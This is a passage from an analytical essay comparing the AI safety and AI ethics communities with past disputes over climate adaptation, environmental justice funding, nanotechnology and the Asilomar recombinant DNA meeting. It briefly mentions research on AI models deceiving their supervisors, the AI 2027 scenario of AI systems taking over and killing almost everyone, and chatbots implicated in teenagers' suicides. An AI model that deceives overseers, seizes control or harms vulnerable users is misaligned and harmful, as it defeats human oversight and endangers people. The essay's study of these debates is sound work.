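In the climate debate, the accusation of distraction was mostly the reverse of the one in AI. Advocates of mitigation, who were trying to prevent a future catastrophe, made it against people concerned with nearer dangers. They feared that if sea walls made warming bearable, voters would have less reason to pay for emission cuts. AI has no close equivalent to this fear, because repairing biased hiring software would not make extinction any more bearable. The complaint by Pielke and colleagues that a distant danger was hiding present ones is closer to the distraction argument in AI.

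The two climate groups also accepted the same physical science. *LA Times on Adaptation* (Pielke, 2008) called some advocates of adaptation "nonskeptical heretics" because they accepted the IPCC's findings but rejected common assumptions about policy. AI safety and AI ethics researchers have no such agreement about extinction. Flood damage persuaded people who already agreed that the climate was warming, but a sceptic can't learn from a wrongful arrest whether superintelligence is possible.

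Grunewald believes that agreement about the size of AI's risks would end the dispute over distraction. The climate case gives some reason to doubt this, since people who accepted the same science still argued about distraction for about fifteen years. Agreement on the science may eventually have helped end the argument, because anyone who accepted that past emissions had made some warming inevitable would find it hard to call preparing for it pointless.

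Another possible comparison is air pollution, an immediate danger that climate change might have overshadowed. It contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide. Grunewald cites Santosh Harish, who thinks climate change did not distract from it, because rich countries turned to climate change only after bringing air pollution under control and poor countries never forgot about it. The share of deaths from air pollution has fallen over the past three decades, but Grunewald concedes that it might have fallen faster if climate change had received less attention.

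Developing countries also had a formal place in the negotiations and could delay an agreement that ignored them. People harmed by AI systems have no comparable power in a legislature or at an AI summit. They depend on someone already taking part to ask for a separate share of the agenda for their concerns.

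## Does funding keep the communities apart?

Even if AI safety and AI ethics take little attention from each other, they might still compete for money. In *Social Movement Industries*, the sociologists Zald and McCarthy (1979) treated campaign groups with similar goals as firms in one industry, which compete for donations, volunteers and leadership of the cause.

### What scarcity should do

Zald and McCarthy's first hypothesis is that such organisations will conflict more often when spare money becomes scarce. The NAACP, a large American civil rights organisation, and its Legal Defense Fund had separated in 1957 for tax reasons. Donors confused the two for the next 22 years, and gifts meant for one often went to the other. But their dispute became much more bitter in the late 1970s, as money for civil rights groups was shrinking. By contrast, the American Civil Liberties Union took up abortion,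 women's rights and opposition to the Vietnam War in the early 1970s, when donors were generous. This put it in competition with several established groups, but there was little open conflict.

Grants from foundations and governments can cause more conflict between groups than individual donations do. Someone who gives to one group can also give to another, and will probably be asked to, but a foundation with a fixed budget has to turn most applicants down. According to Zald and McCarthy, groups that cannot get these grants start to attack the legitimacy of those that can, especially if everyone knows who received what. A funder can reduce the conflict by making grants to coalitions instead of choosing one applicant among many.

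Shared supporters also discourage leaders from attacking other groups. About 30% of the members of Common Cause, a group that campaigns for cleaner government, also belonged to the League of Women Voters, so neither group's leaders could attack the other without offending some of their own members. Zald and McCarthy expected the worst conflict among organisations with few shared supporters.

Suppose that AI safety groups depend on one set of donors and AI ethics groups on another, and that neither set would consider funding the other field. If the safety donors cut their budgets, safety groups would compete harder with each other, but ethics groups would be unaffected. A funding shortage should therefore not cause conflict between the two fields. But groups could also attack the other field without risking their funding, because no shared donor would object. Separate funding could help explain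 why a quarrel continues, though not why it began.

This is derived from hypotheses that Zald and McCarthy illustrated with examples but did not test. It also leaves out resentment. If one field is visibly richer, people in the other may question its legitimacy even though they never had a chance of getting its money.

### The letters to the Group of Ten

A 1990 dispute between the Group of Ten and the environmental justice movement in the United States involved both money and legitimacy. The Group of Ten was a nickname for ten large national environmental organisations, including the Sierra Club, the National Wildlife Federation and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC). The environmental justice movement fights the concentration of pollution in poor communities and communities of colour. A 1987 church study had shown that toxic waste sites were mostly in such communities, but the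 large groups did not regard cleaning up the sites as environmental work, according to High Country News.

The large groups received two letters accusing them of racism. The first came from the Gulf Coast Tenant Leadership Development Project, a New Orleans housing group that had begun to fight local polluters. Paul Ruffins, a black environmentalist and magazine editor, described both letters later that year and quoted the first letter's statement that "racism and the whiteness of the environmental movement are our Achilles heel".

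The Southwest Organizing Project (1990) sent the second letter from Albuquerque in March, with about a hundred signatures. The signatories criticised the Sierra Club and the Wilderness Society for supporting a national monument in New Mexico that took in 13,000 acres of the Pueblo of Acoma's ancestral land. They also criticised the National Audubon Society and others for opposing sheep grazing on which a successful Chicano business depended. They objected that the large groups had hardly any people of colour in senior posts and took money from companies such as Exxon, Dow Chemical and Waste Management. They argued that organisations accountable to polluters could not represent the people pollution was killing.

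They told the large groups to stop operating in communities of colour within 60 days, and not to resume until people from those communities made up 35% to 40% of their staff. They also wanted the groups to stop fundraising there until the two sides had met. Existing staffing was far below the target. An informal 1988 survey of eleven environmental organisations, which Ruffins cites, found that minorities made up 1.8% of professional staff and held six board seats in total.

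Competition for money was part of the background. The Los Angeles Times' *Race, Poverty Issues Grow Among Environmentalists* quoted Gerry Stover, who recruited minority staff for the large groups, as saying that local activists tended to be "jealous" because the large groups got "all the attention and the money". The article also suggested that small groups might eventually seek many of the same foundation grants as the large ones, and that their racial make-up could give them an advantage.

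However, the dispute broke out while the large organisations were growing, which does not fit the scarcity hypothesis. The Albuquerque signatories complained about where the money came from and what it did to the judgement of those who took it, and did not ask for a share of anybody's grants. Zald and McCarthy's point about legitimacy fits better, because the large groups had the money and often claimed to speak for people who had neither chosen them nor been consulted.

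### The summit and what followed

The large groups took the letters seriously. The Sierra Club and others invited local activists to meet them and promised to recruit more minority staff. Within weeks, NRDC joined a lawsuit against a toxic waste incinerator planned for a minority neighbourhood in the Los Angeles area. Michael Fischer, the Sierra Club's director, told High Country News that he first felt "irritation and resentment" at the letter. He then used the letter to press his own board, where one member had accused him of turning a conservation group into a "social welfare organization".

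In October 1991 about 650 people attended the First National People of Color Environmental Leadership Summit in Washington. They adopted 17 principles of environmental justice, including a right to take part as equal partners at every level of decision-making. Fischer and John Adams, the head of NRDC, sat on stage through three hours of criticism and had three minutes to reply. The following year the Sierra Club began an environmental justice programme, which by 2010 had twelve organisers and a budget of about $1 million a year.

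Kevin DeLuca, a communication scholar at the University of Utah, objected even to that sum, because money the Sierra Club spent on cities could not go to wild land. Some justice activists were dissatisfied for the opposite reason. A response in High Country News' *Letter of intent* denies that people of colour had wanted a place in the existing environmental agenda, and describes their aim as a broader struggle for economic and social justice. A programme inside the Sierra Club could offer such a place without meeting that broader aim. Ruffins had recommended both hiring people of colour and giving independent minority groups grants, training, office space and access to mailing lists.

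Independent groups received little funding. *Green of Another Color*, a report written to improve relations between foundations and the movement, described "gross underfunding". Dorceta Taylor and Molly Blondell of Yale later examined about $4.9 billion in grants that 220 foundations made from 2015 to 2017. Environmental justice received $43.4 million, or 0.9%, while the Sierra Club alone received $213 million, according to Nonprofit Quarterly. A New School study cited by the Kresge Foundation found that 1.3% of $1.34 billion from 12 national environmental funders went to justice groups led by people of colour.

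Here the two sides did draw on the same foundations, but the large groups were much better at getting grants. Taylor and Blondell describe teams of grant writers who apply to scores of funders, and foundations that limit their risk by choosing well-known groups. A small group without such a team could lose out even if nobody disliked its cause.

### A partial reunion

In October 2018, NRDC and the Center for American Progress joined with a justice organisation, the Center for Earth, Energy and Democracy, to start a forum to build trust between national groups and justice groups. Its members assumed they could find "a few areas" where they supported the same policies. The forum led to the Equitable and Just National Climate Platform in 2019.

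Six national organisations and about a dozen justice groups wrote the joint climate platform. Earthjustice's *Environmental Justice and National Environmental Groups Advance a Historic Joint Climate Platform* lists the national ones as the Center for American Progress, Earthjustice, the League of Conservation Voters, NRDC, the Sierra Club and the Union of Concerned Scientists. Of these six, only NRDC, the Sierra Club and Earthjustice (called the Sierra Club Legal Defense Fund in 1990) had belonged to the Group of Ten. Richard Moore, one of the justice leaders, called the agreement "a long time coming". He had signed the Albuquerque letter as co-director of the Southwest Organizing Project.

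The national groups made the more visible concessions. NRDC's *Advancing Bold Equitable and Just Climate Action* admitted that major environmental groups, including NRDC, had not done enough to involve the communities most exposed to pollution. The national groups also agreed that climate policy must reduce local air pollution as well as greenhouse gases, and they promised to help raise money for justice groups. The justice groups signed a national climate plan alongside organisations they had long accused of ignoring them. The forum's published commitments include no staffing quota like the one in 1990. Some distrust remained. At the launch, Beverly Wright of the Deep South Center for Environmental Justice recalled that national groups had cut off support to Louisiana after black communities there won victories.

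### Whether the money moved

Grants for environmental justice did increase. *Tracking the Field* (Environmental Grantmakers Association, 2024) reports that the association's member foundations gave $172 million for environmental justice in 2021, nearly four times as much as in 2017. Its figures imply that environmental justice's share of their environmental grants rose from about 2.5% to 7.5%, and that most of the increase came after 2019.

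The platform probably explains only part of the increase. The association links the increase to the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd in May 2020, when its members pledged at least $900 million for racial equity. It also notes that funders and applicants had become much more likely to describe their work in terms of justice, so some of the growth may be relabelling. It counts grants by topic rather than by recipient, so a grant to the Sierra Club for work on environmental justice would count. The totals also depend heavily on how environmental justice is defined. The same association's figures imply about $44 million for 2017 alone, as much as Taylor and Blondell found over three years.

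The recipients changed more slowly. In 2021 the best-funded 3% of organisations still received half the money, down from 58% in 2015. The Donors of Color Network asks funders to pledge 30% of their climate grants to groups led by people of colour. By April 2023 the pledge had 33 signatories and had brought in more than $120 million, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Climate Funders Justice Pledge Brings In More Than $120 Million* (2023), but nine of the 33 had promised only to publish their figures.

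The increase in grants for environmental justice mostly did not come at the expense of other environmental causes. Members' total giving rose by about $500 million between 2017 and 2021, roughly four times the rise in environmental justice grants, and water was the only broad subject whose funding fell. Total giving reached $2.7 billion in 2022, according to the Environmental Grantmakers Association's *New EGA Report* (2024). This part of the story does fit Zald and McCarthy's expectation that groups get on better when money is plentiful.

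The coalition, which adopted the name Platform for Just Climate in 2026, has since pursued far larger sums from the government. It says in *Our Story* that two federal laws of 2021 and 2022 put about $120 billion into its priorities. That total includes spending on drinking water and lead pipes, which had many other supporters, so it does not measure what the coalition achieved. In 2025 Congress cut funding for several programmes the coalition had backed. The coalition survived and now has over 300 signatories.

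The national and justice groups reached their agreement before most of the new money arrived, so they did not need equal funding to work together. The agreement did include a promise to raise funds for the poorer side.

### Who pays for AI safety and AI ethics

A few very rich people from the technology industry provide most of the charitable money for AI safety. Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, mainly distributes the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It supports work on what it calls transformative AI, meaning AI that could change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The Survival and Flourishing Fund mainly advises Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped create Skype, on grants to improve humanity's long-term prospects.

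AI ethics groups rely more on established foundations with broad social aims. When Gebru started DAIR in 2021, its first backers included the Ford, MacArthur and Open Society foundations. In October 2025 Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla, Omidyar Network and six other funders launched Humanity AI, which aims to give people more say over how AI develops. Its five subjects are democracy, education, the humanities and culture, work and the economy, and security.

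Governments fund both fields. The UK's AI Security Institute started the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund research on keeping advanced AI under control, with Anthropic and Amazon Web Services among its partners. Public money for AI ethics is harder to trace because much of it comes through ordinary research grants in computing, law and social science.

| Funder | Amount | What the amount covers |
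|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | About $40 million | One call for technical AI safety research, planned to run for five months in 2025 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | About $34 million | All grants recommended in its 2025 round, most but not all of them for AI |
| Humanity AI | $500 million | Planned grants by ten foundations over five years, on all five subjects |
| Alignment Project | £15 million at its launch, £27 million by February 2026 | Research grants on AI alignment, from governments, companies and charities |

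Adding up these amounts to judge which field is richer would be misleading. The Coefficient Giving figure covers a single call and leaves out its other AI safety grants, including those for policy and training. Humanity AI's pledge comes to about $100 million a year, more than the first two rows combined, but it could include a school project or a theatre production that few people would call AI ethics research. Some of it may also be money that the foundations would have spent on similar work anyway, and a pledge for the next five years isn't directly comparable to grants already paid.

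The largest missing figure is what AI companies spend, so any claim about which field has more money in total is a guess. The companies employ many of the people who work on AI safety and give them computing power that no charity could afford, but they do not publish comparable accounts of the cost. They also pay for work on fairness and privacy, through their own staff and outside grants. In 2019, for example, Amazon and the US National Science Foundation agreed to put up to $10 million each into research on fairness in AI.

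### One pool or two

AI safety and AI ethics seem to draw most of their charitable money from separate pools. Money refused to one is unlikely to go to the other, so neither loses much when the other wins a grant. Coefficient Giving also pays for malaria prevention, farm animal welfare and protection against pandemics, so an AI safety proposal there competes with those causes and with other AI safety proposals. At the Ford Foundation, a proposal on biased hiring software competes with Ford's other work on inequality.

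The funding pools overlap in places. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round had a separate track for fairness projects, which some AI ethics groups might have entered. University posts are limited, and a research council that announces a programme on "trustworthy AI" will receive applications from both fields. Many of the authors whom Roytburg and Miller classed as mixed could presumably apply as either. Competition is therefore most likely among academics seeking public money and least likely among advocacy groups with their own donors.

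Two funding shocks show how little the communities compete when their money comes from separate pools. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and with it the Future Fund, which had been giving large sums to AI safety. The public quarrel over the pause letter began four months later, but the lost funding does not seem to have caused it. The safety groups that lost grants were not competing with Gebru and her co-authors for replacements, and the statement on the pause letter did not discuss grants. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation began cancelling awards that it associated with diversity or with research on misinformation. This hurt parts of AI ethics much more than AI safety, and cutting AI safety research would not have brought the money back.

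### Competition and dependence

Separate donors can still keep the fields apart, because each organisation depends on donors with particular aims. A safety group might have a grant to study whether models deceive their supervisors, and an ethics group might have one to help workers challenge automated dismissals. If the two groups wanted to spend three months designing an audit law together, the safety group would have to persuade its donor that the law reduces the risk of catastrophe, and the ethics group would have to persuade its donor that the law helps workers. If either donor refused, the project would fail, even though the groups had never competed for anything.

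Competition and dependence also have different remedies. More money makes competition less severe, but it does little about dependence if it comes from the same donors with the same aims. More money could even reduce contact between the communities, since a field that can pay for its own conferences and fellowships has less need of anyone else's.

Many complaints about money in AI are about dependence on funders. Maréchal warned progressives against allying with effective altruists out of concern that the altruists' donations bought influence in Washington, not because AI ethics groups had lost a grant. The Albuquerque signatories made the same kind of complaint about Exxon and Dow. Employees of AI companies face a similar suspicion, which affects their credibility as well as their budgets.

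Donors look for people who already agree with them, so a researcher who fears extinction may have a grant from Coefficient Giving because of that fear. Relying on a donor therefore does not prove that anyone has changed their views for money. Donors' choices still affect the field, because people with other views find it harder to stay employed.

Zald and McCarthy thought that grants to coalitions encourage cooperation, and such grants could help here by paying for the time that neither group's usual donor will cover. They also noted that the Ford Foundation had helped create the Southwest Council of La Raza to unite Mexican-American organisations in several states, but they doubted that the unity that funders prefer always makes a movement more effective. A donor who offered money for joint work on AI would probably attract some applicants who were more interested in the money than in working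 together.

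## Who is accepted as an expert on a technology's risks?

A well-funded community can still lack legitimacy if other experts, officials and journalists doubt its members' expertise. In early disputes over expertise in nanotechnology and genetic engineering, scientists in both fields pursued the three goals of boundary-work that Gieryn described: expelling rivals, expanding into new territory and protecting their autonomy. The nanotechnology researchers expelled the people who had first warned about the field. The genetic engineers gave the first warning themselves, then limited what they would discuss and with whom.

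### How nanotechnology outgrew its founder

K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, popularized the word "nanotechnology" in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He imagined "molecular assemblers", machines small enough to build things molecule by molecule. Assemblers might end pollution and greatly lengthen human life. But if they could also copy themselves, they might run out of control and consume every living thing, leaving only a "gray goo" of tiny machines. Drexler thought somebody would eventually build assemblers, so he and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute to help society prepare.

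*Rage against Self-replicating Machines* (Granqvist and Laurila, 2011) traces what happened next through interviews, congressional hearings, newspaper stories, Foresight's newsletter and the news pages of the journal *Science*. Chemists and physicists took over Drexler's word, "nanotechnology", and redefined it by size to mean any work on structures up to about 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) across, which included much of what they were already doing. They were expanding into a field that Drexler's followers had named, and they had a practical reason. In the late 1990s the budget for biomedical research was growing fast while money for physics, chemistry and engineering stagnated. A lobbyist told Granqvist and Laurila that nanotechnology was one way to get politicians excited about the physical sciences.

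The scientists adopted Drexler's term "nanotechnology" and shared his excitement about it. Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who won a Nobel Prize in 1996, spoke at two Foresight conferences and later said that *Engines of Creation* had got him started in the field. In 1999 he told Congress that nanotechnology would revolutionise industry and people's lives. In January 2000 President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a multibillion-dollar research programme, in a speech in which he asked what would happen if people could arrange atoms one by one.

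After that, the warnings became a liability. In April 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, wrote in *Wired* that nanotechnology and other new technologies might wipe out humanity. Michael Crichton's 2002 novel *Prey*, about an escaped swarm of tiny machines, had a first printing of more than 1.5 million copies. Scientists had just watched Europeans turn against genetically modified food and feared the same reaction to nanotechnology. Those who had moved into the field now tried to exclude the people who had named it. Steven Block, a biophysicist at Stanford, said that researchers had to divorce themselves from "the lunatic fringe".

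### What Drexler and Smalley disagreed about

On 1 December 2003, *Chemical & Engineering News*, the magazine of the American Chemical Society, printed four letters between Drexler and Smalley under the title *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, with an introduction by Rudy Baum (2003). The technical question was whether anyone could build an assembler.

In 2001, Smalley had raised two objections to a machine that would place atoms one at a time. It would also have to control the other atoms nearby, so it would need many "fingers", and these would be too fat to fit into the space because they would themselves be made of atoms. They would also be too sticky, because an atom would bond to the finger holding it. Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would hold whole molecules and bring them together in the right position,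 and the atoms would stay in place because they were already bonded to their neighbours. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells, already do precise chemistry without fingers.

Smalley then asked what would take the place of enzymes in Drexler's machines. He wrote that pushing two molecules together usually causes a reaction, but seldom the one you want, and that an enzyme produces the right one by surrounding the molecules and guiding them. Known enzymes work in water, where nobody can make steel or silicon crystals. Drexler replied that mechanical positioning would prevent most unwanted reactions, since molecules would meet only where the machine brought them together, and that engineers could choose reactions that worked reliably. Smalley expected there to be very few such reactions.

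Smalley had a strong case against one design but had not shown that every design must fail. Drexler had detailed calculations but no working device. An expert committee judged in the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) that Drexler's arguments used accepted science but that many of the key steps had not been demonstrated. Calculating that a structure would be stable does not show how to make it. However, researchers had already used a microscope tip to carry out every step of a simple chemical reaction, and there was evidence that biological systems could work in conditions far outside those of a living cell. The committee concluded that nobody could yet predict what such manufacturing systems could do. No one has built an assembler since, which fits Smalley's view, though few people have had much money to try.

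In *The Drexler-Smalley Debate on Nanotechnology*, Bueno argues that Drexler and Smalley deadlocked partly because they had different ideas about the field's goals, methods and theories. Smalley wanted to see chemistry that would work in practice, Drexler asked whether any physical law ruled out a molecular assembler, and neither accepted the other's standard of proof.

The letters were also about who could speak for nanotechnology. Drexler accused Smalley of attacking a straw man and listed his own technical publications. Smalley said that Drexler lived in a "pretend world", and ended by describing schoolchildren near Houston who had written essays for his visit. Nearly half of the essays he read assumed that self-replicating robots were possible, and most of the writers were deeply worried. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler. Besides excluding Drexler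 from the field, this accusation protected the chemists' autonomy by blaming public fear on somebody outside chemistry.

Kaplan and Radin (2011) argue in *Bounding an emerging technology* that the journalists were drawing boundaries as well. They use the term "para-scientific media" for publications such as *Chemical & Engineering News*, which have close ties to scientific journals but also address other audiences. Editors and writers at these publications reduced a complex set of uncertainties about nanotechnology to two opposed positions. This attracted readers and influenced policy and research agendas, but it left little room for people who doubted that assemblers were possible and still wanted the long-term risks studied.

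### What nanotechnologists gained

Two days after the letters appeared, President George W. Bush signed the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), which authorised about $3.7 billion over four years. An earlier version of the bill had ordered a study of "molecular manufacturing", Drexler's newer name for his idea. According to The New Atlantis, a magazine sympathetic to Drexler, an official of the industry group NanoBusiness Alliance admitted that the group had asked Senator John McCain's staff to remove the study. The final version called for a study of "molecular self-assembly", which chemists could already do.

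The expulsion was incomplete. Congress also ordered a study of responsible development that had to cover self-replicating machines and their release into the environment. The National Research Council's committee then chose to assess molecular manufacturing anyway.

Most discussion of risk nevertheless moved to the toxicity of very small particles. According to Granqvist and Laurila, scientists tried to draw attention away from self-replicating machines by pointing to toxicity as a more plausible danger. In April 2003 Peterson testified at a congressional hearing on the social implications of nanotechnology, and long-term dangers dominated the discussion. When the National Nanotechnology Initiative held a large workshop on the same subject that December, no futurists took part. In July 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering published a joint report that treated self-replicating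 machines as too remote to need regulation. They advised laboratories and factories to handle manufactured nanoparticles as if they were hazardous, and regulators to treat a chemical in nanoparticle form as a new substance.

The new focus had scientific merit, whatever the motives behind it. In 2008 British researchers found that long carbon nanotubes injected into mice caused asbestos-like inflammation. Toxicologists could test this danger with materials that factories already made, whereas nobody could experiment on an assembler. But the scientists had shifted attention away from Drexler's fear without showing that it was unfounded.

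Granqvist and Laurila report that public funding for nanotechnology grew tenfold in both the United States and the European Union between 2000 and 2005. US budget figures show a smaller rise, from roughly $270 million to $1.2 billion. Expelling Drexler cannot explain all of this growth, because it had begun before most of the attacks on him. The scientists won the funding partly by borrowing his vision, and distancing themselves from him helped to protect that funding. They also gained the authority to decide which dangers were worth studying. Almost every major American university with natural sciences set up a nanotechnology centre or programme.

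Foresight received no government money. By 2005 it had largely stopped warning about nanotechnology, and was playing down self-replication and promoting the technology's benefits. Drexler later worked on the risks of AI at Bostrom's institute in Oxford.

### Asilomar and the city council

In genetic engineering, the first warnings came from leading researchers. In 1972 Paul Berg and colleagues at Stanford made a recombinant DNA molecule, which combines genetic material from different sources. One source was a virus that causes cancer in animals, and other biologists worried that bacteria carrying such DNA might escape and spread disease. In 1974 Berg and others asked scientists everywhere to suspend certain experiments. The following February they met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide how to resume.

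About 150 people attended the meeting (Cobb, 2025, *Money and murder*). Most were American scientists, and the rest included company representatives, government officials, 16 journalists and a few lawyers. One of the lawyers, Alexander Capron, told Michigan Public (2025) that the lawyers had warned the scientists that others would step in if the scientists did not take the lead in being careful. The scientists therefore had a reason to protect their autonomy as well as to prevent accidents. Almost nobody at the meeting represented laboratory technicians or people who lived near laboratories.

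The organisers, who included Berg, Maxine Singer and David Baltimore, limited the agenda to laboratory hazards, leaving out weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) reports that the organisers feared an alarmist reaction, although they knew many participants were worried about biological warfare. They said a 1972 international convention already covered the subject. The Soviet Union had signed that convention and sent three scientists to Asilomar, yet it was proposing secret weapons research that used recombinant DNA.

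By the fourth day the scientists had agreed to resume most experiments, with precautions matched to the estimated danger. Riskier work would need more secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The agreement led to guidelines from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in 1976, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia.

Science for the People, an organisation of left-wing scientists, had objected in an open letter to the meeting. Its members argued that molecular biologists could no more be trusted to regulate their own research than the tobacco industry could to limit cigarettes. They wanted the public to help judge the risk and take part in the decision, together with the technicians, students and cleaners whom an accident would hurt first. These critics included molecular biologists, so they were hard to dismiss as ignorant of the science.

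In Cambridge, Massachusetts, residents from outside the field helped judge the risks of recombinant DNA research. Harvard planned a laboratory there for moderately hazardous experiments. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called public hearings in June and July 1976 and asked the scientists to speak in plain English. Biologists testified on both sides. The city council then asked for a pause in the riskier work and appointed a review board of residents, none of whom worked on recombinant DNA. After hearing evidence for months, the board recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines and some extra safeguards, and the council made these requirements law in February 1977.

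The residents reached nearly the same conclusion as the scientists, which weakens the argument that outsiders would have panicked at Asilomar. They also added protections the scientists had not proposed. But their board had months to study the subject and could draw on more than a year of further discussion, while the scientists at Asilomar had less than a week.

### Caution or control

*The Asilomar Conference*, a case study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats the meeting as a success that people working on AI risk might learn from. Scientists had suspended promising experiments before anyone was hurt, then agreed on precautions that governments could adopt. Nobody has traced an epidemic to recombinant DNA research, and NIH relaxed its rules as evidence of safety accumulated. The narrow agenda probably helped, since scientists who also had to settle the ethics of altering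 human beings would have been unlikely to agree on laboratory standards in the few days they had.

But the lack of accidents may mean only that the danger was small. Distillations reports that the geneticist James Watson, who had signed the 1974 appeal, came to think so and called the moratorium "a silly emotional response".

The critics argue that the scientists defined the problem so that only they were qualified to solve it. Biologists knew more than anyone about whether a bacterium could survive outside a laboratory, but they had no special knowledge of whether governments would keep a treaty or who should profit from altered organisms. By leaving out questions like the last two, the scientists could say that the experts had dealt with the risks.

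Both readings can be right, because the scientists took real precautions against accidents and also kept control of the decision. Leaving out weapons was the most serious part of the narrowing, since the reason given for it turned out to be false, though a session on weapons might not have stopped the Soviet programme. The scientists' control didn't last long. By 1977 activists wanted a ban, members of Congress wanted new laws, and Berg told a senator that the whole exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous".

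In February 2025 scientists and others met at Asilomar to mark fifty years since the 1975 meeting, this time with biological weapons on the programme. Luis Campos, a historian of science who helped organise the anniversary meeting, told Michigan Public that the original had become a "mythical sort of event" that people invoke in all sorts of ways. He kept hearing echoes of 1975 in the discussions of new research, and he thinks people still reason in very familiar ways even as the technologies change.

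### How AI safety made its own experts

Drexler's followers depended on universities and government agencies to recognise them, whereas AI safety researchers built much of what they needed themselves (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024). An epistemic culture is the set of practices by which a group produces knowledge and decides what to believe. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, the 2024 paper, identifies four practices that sustain this culture among AI safety researchers: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

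Career advice, online forums, forecasting and prizes can each turn a newcomer to AI safety into an expert without help from a university. A student might choose the field on the advice of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that grew out of effective altruism, then post an argument on LessWrong. Readers vote on posts, and the votes of established members count for more. Forecasters assign probabilities to events such as the arrival of AGI, which lets members of the community state and compare their beliefs in a common form. Funders also award prizes for arguments they find persuasive. In 2022 the Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could greatly change its estimates of the danger from AI.

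This system lets people without degrees contribute, and it rewards quick public criticism. It also means that people who already share many assumptions decide which arguments are good. The Future Fund offered money to sceptics as well as believers, but sceptics had to persuade the fund's own judges.

Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine parallel communities in depth, so they cannot show that AI safety is unusual in this respect. AI ethics also has its own conferences, institutes and funders, and reviewers who share assumptions. Ahmed and colleagues describe present-day harms as "well-documented", while the abstract of a Princeton CITP talk on the research refers to AI safety's "moral convictions and knowledge claims". Other writers have already used the study in disputes over who counts as an expert, as in Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*. None of this makes the study's description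 inaccurate, but the study also contributes to the boundary-work it describes.

Others try to settle the question with a definition. *What Is AI Safety?* defends a broad one, under which most AI ethics researchers would also be AI safety researchers. This would expand the field of AI safety, and some ethics researchers would see that as a takeover.

Governments also decide which risks official bodies study. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US government dropped "safety" from its institute's name. The British decision excluded bias, a central subject of AI ethics, from the work of an official body on AI risk, much as the 2003 change of wording had removed Drexler's question from an official study.

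### Peer review and technical skill

Critics of AI safety often point out that much of its work appears without peer review, in which other specialists check a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk escaped academia's drawbacks by building a separate intellectual world, but perhaps also lost some of academia's strengths.

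*AI 2027* shows an advantage and a disadvantage of publishing outside journals. The scenario, which a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published on a website in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research and, in one ending, killing almost everyone. Within weeks the US vice-president, JD Vance, said he had read it. In June a physicist who writes as "titotal" published a long critique of the forecasting model behind it, and the forecasters replied in detail. This exchange would probably have taken longer in a journal. But a journal's editor could have required changes before publication, whereas many of the scenario's readers would never have seen the critique.

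Some of the demand for higher standards comes from people who work on AI safety. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, many of them at the AI Security Institute, compared studies of deceptive AI models with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They warned against relying on anecdotes and reading human motives into behaviour. They wanted better experiments on the same question, whereas expulsion would have meant rejecting the question as not worth asking.

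Peer review is also an imperfect test of expertise. Reviewers at machine learning conferences can miss errors, and a field's reviewers may reject work because it challenges their assumptions. AI ethics researchers have complained that mainstream machine learning reviewers do the latter, so they have reason to be careful about dismissing others because of where they publish.

Each side can challenge the other's technical expertise. Yudkowsky, who has no university degree, and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Bender, a linguist, and Hanna, a sociologist, had published *The AI Con* four months earlier. Opponents of either book can object that its authors have never built a leading AI model. But building such models doesn't settle the argument, since Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, and LeCun rejects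 the other two's fears of extinction.

Technical skill matters most for claims about how a model works, such as whether it can reason. Other questions, such as whether a city should use face recognition or how large a risk of catastrophe is acceptable, depend on values and institutions, and an engineer may know no more about these than a member of the Cambridge review board.

### Lived experience

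Many AI ethics researchers argue that people harmed by a technology know things about it that its designers do not. This argument widens who counts as an expert, as Science for the People tried to do. In September 2025 a US Senate subcommittee heard testimony from Matthew Raine and Megan Garcia, whose teenage sons had died by suicide after long use of chatbots. Neither was a researcher, but they could describe how the conversations developed and what warning signs a parent would see, which a laboratory test might never reveal.

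A parent's testimony about a child's death is strongest as evidence that a harm exists and that the company's existing safeguards failed to prevent it. It cannot show how common such deaths are or which change to a chatbot would prevent them, so legislators also need psychologists, statisticians and engineers.

Nobody has lived through human extinction, so a rule that gave priority to lived experience would always favour people concerned with present harms, while one that gave priority to technical forecasts would tend to favour those concerned with catastrophe. The AI ethics and AI safety communities therefore each gain standing when their preferred kind of evidence becomes the test of expertise, even if everyone applies the test honestly.

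### Working for the companies

Many AI safety researchers work for the companies whose products they consider dangerous. They can study models before release and sometimes change how colleagues train them. But they may own shares in the company, which can also refuse to publish their results. Biologists at Asilomar had a similar conflict of interest, since those who best understood the experiments also wanted to carry them out.

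Critics with very different politics use these ties to question the researchers' legitimacy. In May 2026 Bender complained that companies warn of catastrophe to distract from present harms. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, had made a similar complaint from the American right in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain regulation that would hurt smaller competitors. They cannot both be right about the same warning, because Bender thinks the warnings help companies avoid regulation, while Sacks thinks they help Anthropic obtain it.

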